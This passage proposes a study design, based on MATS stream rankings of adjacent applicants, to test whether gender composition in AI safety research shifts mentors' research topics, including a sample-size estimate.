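No published study seems to have tested whether a change in AI safety's membership caused a change in its topics. MATS could test this with records it mostly already has. In 2026 each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a research subject) ranked its applicants, and MATS made offers to those at the top. In some streams the last applicant to get an offer will have been a woman and the next on the list a man, and in others the reverse. Mentors often have little reason to prefer one of two adjacent applicants, so which of them got the place is close to chance.

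The first kind of stream would be the group that gained a woman, and the second kind would be the comparison group. Researchers would record the topics of each mentor's papers for several years before and after the fellowship. A language model could sort the abstracts, with authors' names removed, into topics fixed in advance, such as the four problems above, and people would check a sample. If the mentors' earlier papers already differed between the groups, the ranking was not random.

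Researchers could measure the exposure effect in papers that the mentors wrote without the fellow. To measure the composition effect, they would also have to follow the applicants who just missed an offer. If those applicants did the same work elsewhere, the offer changed where the research happened but not the field's agenda.

The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. If 30% of the applicants near the line are women, about 42% of neighboring pairs will contain one woman and one man. With 100 mentors who each rank their own list, that leaves about 20 mentors in each group per cohort. Among the professors who were already at universities when women arrived, the chance of writing a gender-related paper rose by 2 percentage points, to 10%. Reliably detecting a rise that small would take about 3,200 mentors in each group. A fellow who works with a mentor for months may have far more influence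 than a class of undergraduates, but even a rise from 8% to 20% would need about 130 mentors in each group, or six to seven cohorts. MATS would reach that number sooner by pooling its lists with those of other fellowships. The programs would also need to record every applicant's language and nationality to test for effects of either.
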